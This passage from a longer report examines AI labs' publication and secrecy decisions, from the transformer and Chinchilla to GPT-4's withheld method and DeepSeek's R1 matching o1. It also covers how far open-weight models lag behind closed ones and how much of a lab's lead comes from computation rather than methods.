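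This time readers recognized the paper's importance immediately. The blog post *Is the scaling race finally on* called it a "bombshell" about a week after it appeared. In February 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, used the result in LLaMA, a family of smaller models trained on more text. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. Meta offered the weights to researchers, and within about a week somebody had leaked them publicly.

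DeepMind's Chinchilla finding is the clearest case in the table of a lab giving away an advantage it understood. The lab could have kept it to itself while its rivals went on training oversized models. Its researchers were rightly cautious, since they had only two large models to compare, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold despite sizeable errors in the underlying figures.

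### Chain-of-thought prompting

In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large language model solves more problems if it writes out its working. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, the text given to the model, and the model answered a new problem in the same style. This helps because a model produces one token at a time and can use what it has already written, so it doesn't have to get from the question to the answer in one step. On a set of school mathematics problems, the score of Google's largest model rose from about 18% to 57%.

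The technique required no training. It worked well only on models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, but outsiders could already rent access to one from OpenAI, and Google had tested the technique on that model too. Anyone who read the paper could copy its examples the same day. By May, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google had found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" produced much of the improvement without any examples.

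Google could hardly have kept chain-of-thought prompting secret. Some users of GPT-3 had noticed in 2020 that the model did better at arithmetic when they led it through the steps, and another Google team had published a similar method in November 2021 that involved training models to write out their steps. Once companies were selling access to large models, thousands of customers had a reason to look for better prompts.

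OpenAI later built its reasoning models on the idea, which made it more valuable than it had seemed in 2022. Epoch AI estimated that on some mathematics and science tests, training a model to reason helped roughly as much as using ten times the computation in the first phase of training. Google had published both this idea and the transformer, and OpenAI built leading products on them.

### Instruction tuning with human feedback

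GPT-3 could continue almost any text but was poor at doing what people asked. A user who typed a question might get back a list of similar questions, since such lists are common on the internet. In early 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published a three-step remedy. First, contractors wrote good responses to a range of requests, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to give responses that the reward model scored highly, much as the simulated robot had been trained in 2017.

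People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The following November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained by nearly the same method.

The researchers presented this mainly as progress on alignment, though they could see that customers liked the results. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a "research preview", and its staff were surprised by how much the public liked it.

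OpenAI's rivals were already close to the same method. Google had published a version of instruction tuning that did not use human rankings in September 2021, and Anthropic described an assistant trained on human preferences in April 2022, a month after OpenAI's paper. Anthropic also released its preference data, which OpenAI had not done. Withholding the paper would probably have delayed these two competitors very little. Smaller groups, which could not afford to work out the method by trial and error, had more to gain from it.

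### Would secrecy have lasted?

The case for withholding is weakest for chain-of-thought prompting and instruction tuning, since others found similar methods within months. By 2020, the scaling laws would have been almost as hard to keep secret. Chinchilla was a better candidate for secrecy, because the error it corrected had misled the whole field for two years. Rivals might have taken another year or so to discover the error by trying a longer training run or a different schedule. That estimate is a guess, but even a year's delay would have left them wasting computing power in the meantime.

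The transformer is the most important case and the hardest to judge. Most of its parts were already public. Researchers had used attention in translation since 2014, and several earlier papers had compared the words of a sentence with one another. Teams at Facebook and DeepMind were also trying to avoid word-by-word processing, though with a different kind of network. Nobody else is known to have built a transformer independently at the time. In cryptography, outsiders took two to six years to find public-key methods that GCHQ had kept secret. Machine translation had many more researchers, who read one another's papers within days, so it seems plausible that secrecy would have delayed the transformer by one to three years.

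If so, publication probably brought later systems forward, since OpenAI built GPT on the paper within a year. But the delays from withholding all six ideas can't simply be added together, because chips would have gone on improving and a lab waiting for one idea could have worked on another. Withholding could also have left fewer people able to improve on the transformer. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), many of the most notable innovations came from the organisations with the most computing power, such as OpenAI and Google. Those two might have built the later systems anyway, more slowly, while others fell much further behind.

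In 2017, Google had no particular reason to single out the transformer paper as one to withhold. People now remember it because it succeeded, and have forgotten hundreds of papers from that year that looked just as promising. A cautious lab that wanted to be sure of withholding the important one would have had to hold back most of its good work, and it would have lost many of its researchers to employers that let them publish.

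Labs have since become better at telling which ideas matter, largely because of the scaling laws. They can test a new method on a series of small models, see how the benefit changes with size, and estimate how much it would help a much larger one. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which withheld most other technical details, describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Such forecasts can still miss ideas that help only at a very large scale, or whose benefits don't show up in the loss, as with human feedback. But they give a lab in 2026 a much better chance of recognizing an idea as important as the transformer before publishing it.

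Withholding the old ideas now would achieve nothing, and most of them are still in use. In early 2025, Amodei described the basic transformer as the architecture "that all of today's models use", in an essay quoted in Willison's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The design remains the foundation of the field, though labs have modified it heavily. Labs still train models on human preferences, but now also rely on AI graders and on tasks that a computer can check. Today's reasoning models write out their working without a special prompt. Developers use Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter as a reference point, but deliberately exceed it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train small models for longer because these are cheaper to run. Meta reportedly trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as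 the ratio implies, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

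## When and why did AI labs stop publishing?

The ideas behind ChatGPT had been published before OpenAI launched it in November 2022. Within four months of the launch, Google had restricted what its AI researchers could publish, and OpenAI had released a model without explaining how it was made. OpenAI's leaders had expected since the company's first weeks that they would one day share less for safety reasons, but when they did, their chief scientist said the main reason was competition.

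| When | Who | What they withheld | Reason the lab or its staff gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | The larger versions of GPT-2, for up to nine months | Misuse |
| June 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3's weights | Income, the model's size, and misuse |
| Early 2023 | Google | Findings it had not yet used in products | Competition |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4's size, data and training method | Competition and safety |
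| By February 2024 | Anthropic | Findings about how to make models more capable | Competition, though in 2023 it had cited safety |
| By April 2025 | Google DeepMind | "Strategic" papers, for six months | Competition |

### OpenAI's early plan to share less

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with no need to earn a financial return. OpenAI promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and said it would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015).

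Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, its research director, emailed Elon Musk and the other leaders about an article on a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easier for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. As OpenAI got closer to its goal, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought everyone should benefit from the finished AI but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

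OpenAI (2024) released the exchange eight years later, after Musk sued the company. UPI (2024) dates the email to 2 January 2016. OpenAI left the end of Sutskever's sentence out of the main text of its post. VentureBeat printed the rest, in which he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the time being, "for recruitment purposes".

OpenAI's leaders had therefore decided to start open and close near the end, which is roughly the policy that Bostrom analysed a year later. Sutskever made the safety argument in a private email before OpenAI had a product, so it is hard to dismiss as a commercial excuse invented later. The openness was also partly practical, since it helped a new lab hire people who wanted to publish.

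When OpenAI had 60 full-time researchers and engineers, it said on its "About" page, "We will not keep information private for private benefit". It expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this, while sharing safety research would become more important. The charter did not mention commercial secrecy. By then, though, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, and had decided to set up a profit-making company to raise the money.

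### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI first acted on the charter on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and fill social media with fake posts and spam. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

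OpenAI did publish a paper on GPT-2, a scaled-up version of the earlier GPT. The new model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and was trained to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. The paper reported that the model could answer questions, summarise and translate without further training, though not very well. This was the finding a rival developer most needed. On the disclosure ladder, OpenAI had supplied the demonstration and the paper but withheld the training code and the finished model. Withholding them might stop a spammer, who needs a working model, but it would hardly slow a company that wanted to build a bigger one.

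OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to give everyone else time to prepare. It then released the model in stages, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model nine months after the announcement.

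Other researchers rebuilt GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published theirs some time between OpenAI's last two releases. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, pointed out that OpenAI's delay could work only if such models were hard to replicate. Sagar's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* reports that two graduate students replicated the model with about $50,000 of free computing time from Google. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups with complete replicas before it released the full model. A published description and a modest budget were enough to reproduce GPT-2 within six to nine months.

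OpenAI used the delay to study the risks. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so withholding the full model offered little extra protection. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model.

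That finding is hard to interpret because Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums, where they found talk of misuse but few concrete plans, and they acknowledged that they could not easily observe governments or skilled criminals. The public also had only the weaker versions for most of the nine months. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), has since called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles*, but credited it with leading the company to release its systems step by step.

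Of the closures in the table, this one was most plausibly motivated by safety. OpenAI had no product to protect, and it released the part that would have helped a competitor most. By GPT-3, its motives were mixed. OpenAI published a detailed paper in May 2020 but withheld the weights and sold access to the model. It said that the income would pay for research, that few others could run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused it.

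### The turn in 2023

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it began to withhold the method as well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a transformer that OpenAI trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, and how OpenAI assembled the data and trained the model. OpenAI justified this briefly, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

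The next day Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that OpenAI was keeping the details secret primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He said safety would become an important reason later, when models could easily do a lot of harm. This is good evidence about the motive, because safety was the more flattering explanation and he put it second. It also means that OpenAI was keeping information private for private benefit, which it had once said it would never do.

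He went further in an interview with The Verge, quoted in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, saying that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely and that giving the technology away was a bad idea if it would one day be immensely powerful. He had made this argument privately in a 2016 email. He seems to have held both views sincerely, but by his own account the secrecy around GPT-4 was mainly about competition.

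Google changed its publication rules at about the same time. Fox Business, citing the Washington Post, reports that Google let its researchers publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products. Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019, and some people there thought these had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. They were right about at least the transformer, a Google design that ChatGPT uses. The reported reasons for the change did not include safety.

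Anthropic is harder to classify. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, reports that the company was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive purposes. But in March 2023, Anthropic had explained the same practice as a way to avoid speeding up AI progress, which is very close to Yudkowsky's argument. Both reasons can be true, and an outsider can't tell which one the company would follow if they conflicted.

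The timing suggests that money was the main cause across the industry. A chatbot built largely on published research had recently attracted a huge number of users. No AI system had caused a disaster that winter, and nobody had published a new argument about the dangers of openness. When Albergotti asked the head of one major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the man looked at him as if he were crazy. Albergotti thought such companies had wanted to show off their science a year or two earlier.

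### The embargo at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind had a stronger scientific tradition than most labs, but it tightened its publication rules further. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts a Financial Times report of 1 April 2025 that drew on seven current and former DeepMind research scientists. Generative AI papers that the lab considered "strategic" now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should come out at all. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

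*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that, according to three former researchers, DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit and papers that made Google's Gemini models look worse than other companies' models. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests.

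In the earlier example with five ingredients, a six-month delay before each one became public left the leader seven months ahead, about half its lead under full secrecy. In practice, such a delay could protect the lead more than this, because some papers probably never come out, or less, because researchers change jobs and other labs make the same discoveries themselves.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, saw the rules as the end of an era of openness. In *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025), she said it was hard to imagine DeepMind now releasing something as important as AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, so readily. Her example may not fit, because the reported embargo applies to strategic papers on generative AI, and a lab can be very secretive about language models while still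 publishing biology.

### Who still publishes

In early 2024 Albergotti called Meta "the lone outlier" among the large companies, because it published its research and let almost anyone download its Llama models. But in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety in writing that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without making its weights available. The Chinese company Alibaba, which had given away most of its Qwen models, withheld the weights of its largest one, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025 and sold access instead.

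By contrast, DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with a paper on how to train such a model. OpenAI had published very little on that subject. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September. Moonshot also still gives away strong models, and promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026.

A company that is behind has good commercial reasons to publish, since it has fewer secrets to lose and publishing attracts engineers and users. But one capable lab that publishes can undo much of what the others gain from secrecy, as Joliot-Curie's laboratory did in 1939. Their secrecy then protects only what the publishing lab hasn't yet worked out.

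*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely people use open-weight models by analysing downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of models less than a year old (9.6% for DeepSeek alone), and American developers for 15.8%. The age limit excludes old models that software keeps downloading automatically.

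Even developers who release weights now disclose less about how they made them. Models with disclosed, available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded models without such data more often than models that met the full definition of open source.

Part of that fall may reflect a change in what people download, since the figures count downloads, not developers. Many of the popular models in 2022 were small programs for sorting or comparing text, such as BERT, while later ones generate text, images or video. Besides competition and safety, developers also have a legal reason to hide their data. Fox Business notes that a company could face legal claims if it trained its model on copyrighted material.

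### How much do AI companies publish?

The broadest count of company research covers AI unicorns, which are private start-ups worth more than $1 billion. In July 2026 John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research is done, and his colleagues posted a preprint called *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. They searched for papers from all 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025, and counted a paper only if someone from the company was one of its lead authors.

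They found 2,077 publications, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that the start-ups produced about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of the companies received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received almost 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

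These numbers are weaker evidence that AI companies stopped publishing than they seem. A start-up that has never published anything hasn't stopped. The study also leaves out Google and Meta, which published much of the important work, because they are not start-ups. And Ioannidis and colleagues didn't count blog posts or technical reports on company websites, where many AI companies now announce their results. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face thinks the place of publication matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its work and build on it. By that standard, counting technical reports might not change the picture much, because even a long report, such as GPT-4's, can leave out the method.

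AI research as a whole has become more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Over the same period, the number of papers per year grew from 1,206 to 12,026.

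Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers other researchers could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. That estimate is less reliable because it applies the success rates from a small earlier study, in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers with open code and data (86%) and five of 15 with open data alone (33%). The rise in sharing is large and doesn't depend on those rates.

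The two trends are compatible because conferences can only publish what researchers submit. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that big companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. A student can read and rerun far more AI research in 2026 than in 2014, but still can't learn how OpenAI trained its latest model.

### Does secrecy for profit protect the dangerous findings?

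A lab that keeps a method secret for profit hides it just as well as one that does so out of caution. Both motives also apply to many of the same findings. A new method that makes training ten times cheaper would be worth a lot to a competitor, and for the same reason it would help a careless developer build a dangerous system.

Companies have little to gain from giving such methods away. A drug company can publish a discovery and still rely on a patent, but Nur Ahmed, who studies AI research at the University of Arkansas, told 许 that AI companies often get little in return for disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla, of the University of Alberta, cited the transformer as a cautionary example because Google patented parts of it, but nobody pays Google for them. The labs will therefore probably stay secretive about methods as long as they compete for customers, whatever they come to believe about safety.

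But commercial secrecy can end too early for safety. Under its 2023 rule, Google could publish a finding once its own products had benefited from it. Under the later embargo, Google DeepMind could publish a strategic paper after six months. By then the paper may have lost much of its commercial value, but a less careful developer could still use it. A rule designed for safety would instead depend on whether anyone knew how to control the systems that the finding made possible.

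Profit gives a lab a reason to hide its papers and code, but the lab also has to show customers what it has made. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's method but put the model on sale the same week, and this produced the demonstration effect by showing every rival what such a system could do. A lab worried mainly about a race might have kept quiet about its results too.

Commercial secrecy can also hide findings that safety researchers need. A paper showing that Gemini does worse than a rival's model would do little to help a careless developer build anything, but it might help outsiders find a weakness in a system that many people use. Former Google DeepMind researchers say this was one of the two kinds of paper the lab was most reluctant to release.

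The labs have responded by publishing safety work and withholding the rest, as OpenAI said in its charter that it would. OpenAI's *Hello World*, a post on a newer blog for its alignment researchers, promises early and unfinished work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". This policy reduces the loss to safety research, but it relies on the lab to tell safety findings from other findings, and learning from human preferences turned out to belong to both groups. Altman's 2026 principles leave even more to the company's judgement, because he promises to be transparent about changes in how OpenAI operates but doesn't commit to publishing any research.

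The most serious weakness of commercial secrecy is that it begins late. A company has no commercial reason to hide a finding until it can see what the finding is worth, and it often learns this from a successful product. When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's method in March 2023, the ideas behind ChatGPT had already been published. Sutskever's 2016 safety argument could have justified withholding the ideas that OpenAI found itself, but OpenAI was still hiring and had nothing to sell when it published the first of them. Google learned how valuable the transformer was from a competitor's chatbot, more than five years after publishing it.

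## How fast do rivals match an advance that was never published?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had stopped explaining how it built its models, and it did not publish the method behind o1. Since o1 was a large advance, it is a good test of how long such secrecy lasts. Four months after o1 came out, DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good, with a paper on how to train it.

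### What OpenAI revealed about o1

Google showed in 2022 that a prompt could get a large model to write out its working. OpenAI later trained a model to do this well using *reinforcement learning*, which means training on graded attempts.

Training starts with an ordinary language model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results. The model attempts each problem several times, writing a different chain of thought each time, and the program checks the final answers. Training then makes the words in the successful attempts slightly more probable and the words in the failed ones slightly less so. Nobody has to write sample solutions or grade individual steps. Over many rounds, the chains of thought grow longer, and habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach, become more common.

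OpenAI disclosed a fair amount of this. In its announcement, it named reinforcement learning on chains of thought as the method and included charts showing that o1's scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to work on each problem. On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI also published a few complete chains of thought.

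OpenAI withheld the training algorithm, the problems, the grading and the amount of computation. Customers saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning. This counts as a demonstration on the disclosure ladder, with some strong hints about what a paper would have contained.

### How DeepSeek matched it

The scores below are percentages. DeepSeek published them when it released R1 on 20 January 2025, comparing R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI had released to developers five weeks earlier.

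| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7 | 71.5 |

R1 compares less well with o1 on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI scored o1 at 140.6 and an improved R1, which DeepSeek released in May 2025, at 139.6. But DeepSeek probably used much less computation to train R1. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations for R1, and its speculative guess for o1 is ten times as many.

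The paper explained how DeepSeek turned marks into adjustments. If attempt *i* at a problem earns a mark of *r*ᵢ, the training program gives it the weight

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all the marks) / (standard deviation of the marks)

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, of which four are right and score 1 and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Right attempts count more here because they are rarer. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing, so a developer needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. Older methods used a second large network to estimate how well the model should have done. DeepSeek removed the need for that network by comparing each attempt with the others.

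DeepSeek first tried this on a model with no prior training in reasoning, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%. The company also reported that grading each step of the working had failed, as had searching through a branching tree of possible steps. Many outsiders had suspected that o1 relied on one of these methods, so the paper saved its readers the expense of trying them. Moonshot published a similar recipe in the same week.

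DeepSeek had a head start, having published its training algorithm in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. It previewed its reasoning model only ten weeks after o1's release. The final training was also short. DeepSeek later reported that the first experiment took just over eight days on 512 chips. It therefore spent most of the four months building the underlying model and working out what to do with it, and a rival with less relevant experience might have needed longer.

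### What rivals learned from the release

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, says he heard from a credible source that OpenAI held back the improvements behind o1 for some time before releasing it. In this account, OpenAI's employees believed that other leading companies had already worked out something similar, but those companies were well behind. The release therefore helped rivals far more than OpenAI had expected.

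By this account, secrecy worked surprisingly well until the release. News reports described a reasoning project at OpenAI as early as November 2023, but no competitor released a comparable model in the next ten months. Greenblatt thinks other companies didn't try very hard to copy the work because they weren't sure how important it was or how good the results were. The release made both clear and gave them some clues to the method. He thinks they got many of these clues from using the model rather than from reading OpenAI's announcement.

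This is second-hand testimony from one unnamed source, but the public record fits it. Several labs released their first reasoning models within months of o1. However, DeepSeek and others may already have been close and would have finished at about the same time anyway. This is more plausible for DeepSeek than for the rest, because DeepSeek already had its algorithm in February 2024. Rivals may also have learned from people who changed jobs, or trained on o1's outputs.

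If Greenblatt is right, the demonstration effect has at least two parts. Rivals learn that a particular approach works, so they can stop spending on others, and they learn how well it works, so their managers are willing to give it people and chips. Rivals learn little from a rumour about how well an approach works. A rumour was enough for OpenAI's agents to be put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, but everybody already knew how valuable a solution would be.

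In an earlier case, from biology, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a late-2020 contest for predicting the shapes of proteins. It won by a wide margin but gave only an outline of how the program worked. A small academic team at the University of Washington built its own system from related ideas and, according to Epoch AI, got "pretty close" to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months. DeepMind published its paper and code about a month later. Protein data was public, and the team got this close with far less computing power than DeepMind had, so it had mainly lacked the idea and the confidence that it would work.

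Getting the full benefit of an advance may take much longer than producing a first copy. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on Epoch's index almost doubled in speed in 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that only OpenAI had sped up at that time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement doubled, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same advance arriving a year later.

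By February 2025, Anthropic had released a reasoning model and anyone could read DeepSeek's paper. If nostalgebraist is right, a leading lab with plenty of chips still needed most of another year to use the method at full strength. More people seem to accept the alternative, that AI agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. The data are too sparse to decide between the two explanations.

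The o1 case can be modeled with the earlier five-ingredient example, in which the leader finds one ingredient every six months and the rival needs nine months to find each alone. Suppose the leader publishes nothing, but it releases a product using each ingredient as soon as it finds one, and the rival can copy any ingredient within four months of seeing the product. The rival then finishes in month 34, four months after the leader. The leader would get the same four-month lead by publishing the first four ingredients in full and hiding only the last, since the rival would absorb the fourth by month 25 and need nine more months to find the fifth. If the leader neither published nor released products, its lead would be 15 months.

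### Measuring the catch-up lag

The *catch-up lag* is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another matching it. Researchers mostly measure it for open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI published an estimate in October 2025 and later another covering the first five months of 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates the lag for hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made its own estimate in July and repeats it in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

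| Estimate | Ability | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average since January 2023 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Both general estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Epoch estimates the tests' difficulty and the models' capability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150.

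For the first estimate, Epoch tracked the scores of the best closed and best open-weight models over time, and measured how much later the open-weight models reached each score. It counted a model as having caught up if the remaining difference in score was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored one point less than GPT-4 but counted as matching it after about 14 months. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Individual cases varied even more. In mid-2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model, and the gap reopened when OpenAI released a small version of o1.

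For the second, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date on which no model had been significantly better. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so at face value Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it came out, and it fell a day further behind each day until a better open-weight model replaced it.

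Epoch recalculated the models' scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as matching another if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This gives a lag of four months. A stricter test, requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score, gives six. The choice of test therefore changes the estimate by more than the increase from three months in 2025 to four in 2026, so that increase is weak evidence that open-weight developers are falling further behind.

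The two estimates for hacking overlap, and a later result fits both reasonably well. In December 2026 AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, broke into three simulated networks about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". The lag for general ability may be shorter because developers can prepare for well-known tests more easily than for simulated break-ins.

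### Why the true lag is longer

All these figures count from the day a company releases a model, but the company has usually had it for some time by then. The true lag is therefore the measured lag, plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower did. Suppose a leader releases a model after keeping it private for six months, and four months later a rival releases an equally good one that it had kept private for one month. The measured lag is four months, but the true lag is nine (4 + 6 − 1).

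Leading labs keep some strong models private. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes charts that Anthropic published on 4 December 2026. The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored far above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Epoch can't score an unreleased model unless it has enough public test results, so the lags Epoch measures exclude such models.

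A second bias works in the same direction. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on the public tests. In October 2025, Epoch noted one bias in the other direction, which was that several new open-weight models had too few results to receive a score. Correcting for that would have shortened the latest lag a little.

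For safety work, the more important lag is between the leading lab and its nearest rival, which usually keeps its weights private too. Judging by released models, that lag was very short in autumn 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on Epoch's index and that Google was closer to it than at any time since February. Nobody outside the labs knows whether their unreleased models are equally close, and the o1 case suggests that people inside the labs may not know either. A lab that wrongly believes its rivals have caught up has less reason to spend time on safety.

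### How much of a lead comes from methods?

If rivals fall behind mainly because they have fewer chips, hiding methods protects little. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two causes. They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each one's training computation and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They then fitted this equation:

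ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *a* + *b* log₁₀*C* + period + company + remainder

*y* is the score after a correction for guessing, and *C* is the computation. The period term covers methods that the whole field had adopted by then. The company term covers whatever lets one company do better than others with the same computation, including better data, better engineering and secret algorithms. The remainder covers everything peculiar to one model. The estimate of *b* is 0.79, so ten times the computation would raise a model's corrected score from 50% to about 69%.

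Shared progress over the whole period was worth a 7.5-fold increase in computation. The differences between companies were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its computation and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Within a single company, the more efficient models could get about 41 times as much from the same computation as the less efficient ones, so a company with secret methods evidently doesn't benefit from them in every model.

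At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to computation. They compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best early model in their data, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best late one. The score rose from 30% to 85%, and this is how they account for the rise, in the logarithmic units of the equation:

| Source of the improvement | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More computation | +2.9 |
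| Methods the whole field shared | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's own advantage over Meta | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Methods mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, and companies' own advantages and shared progress contributed about equally. This suggests that secret methods mostly help a company build models of moderate ability with less computation, while a lab stays at the front by buying more chips.

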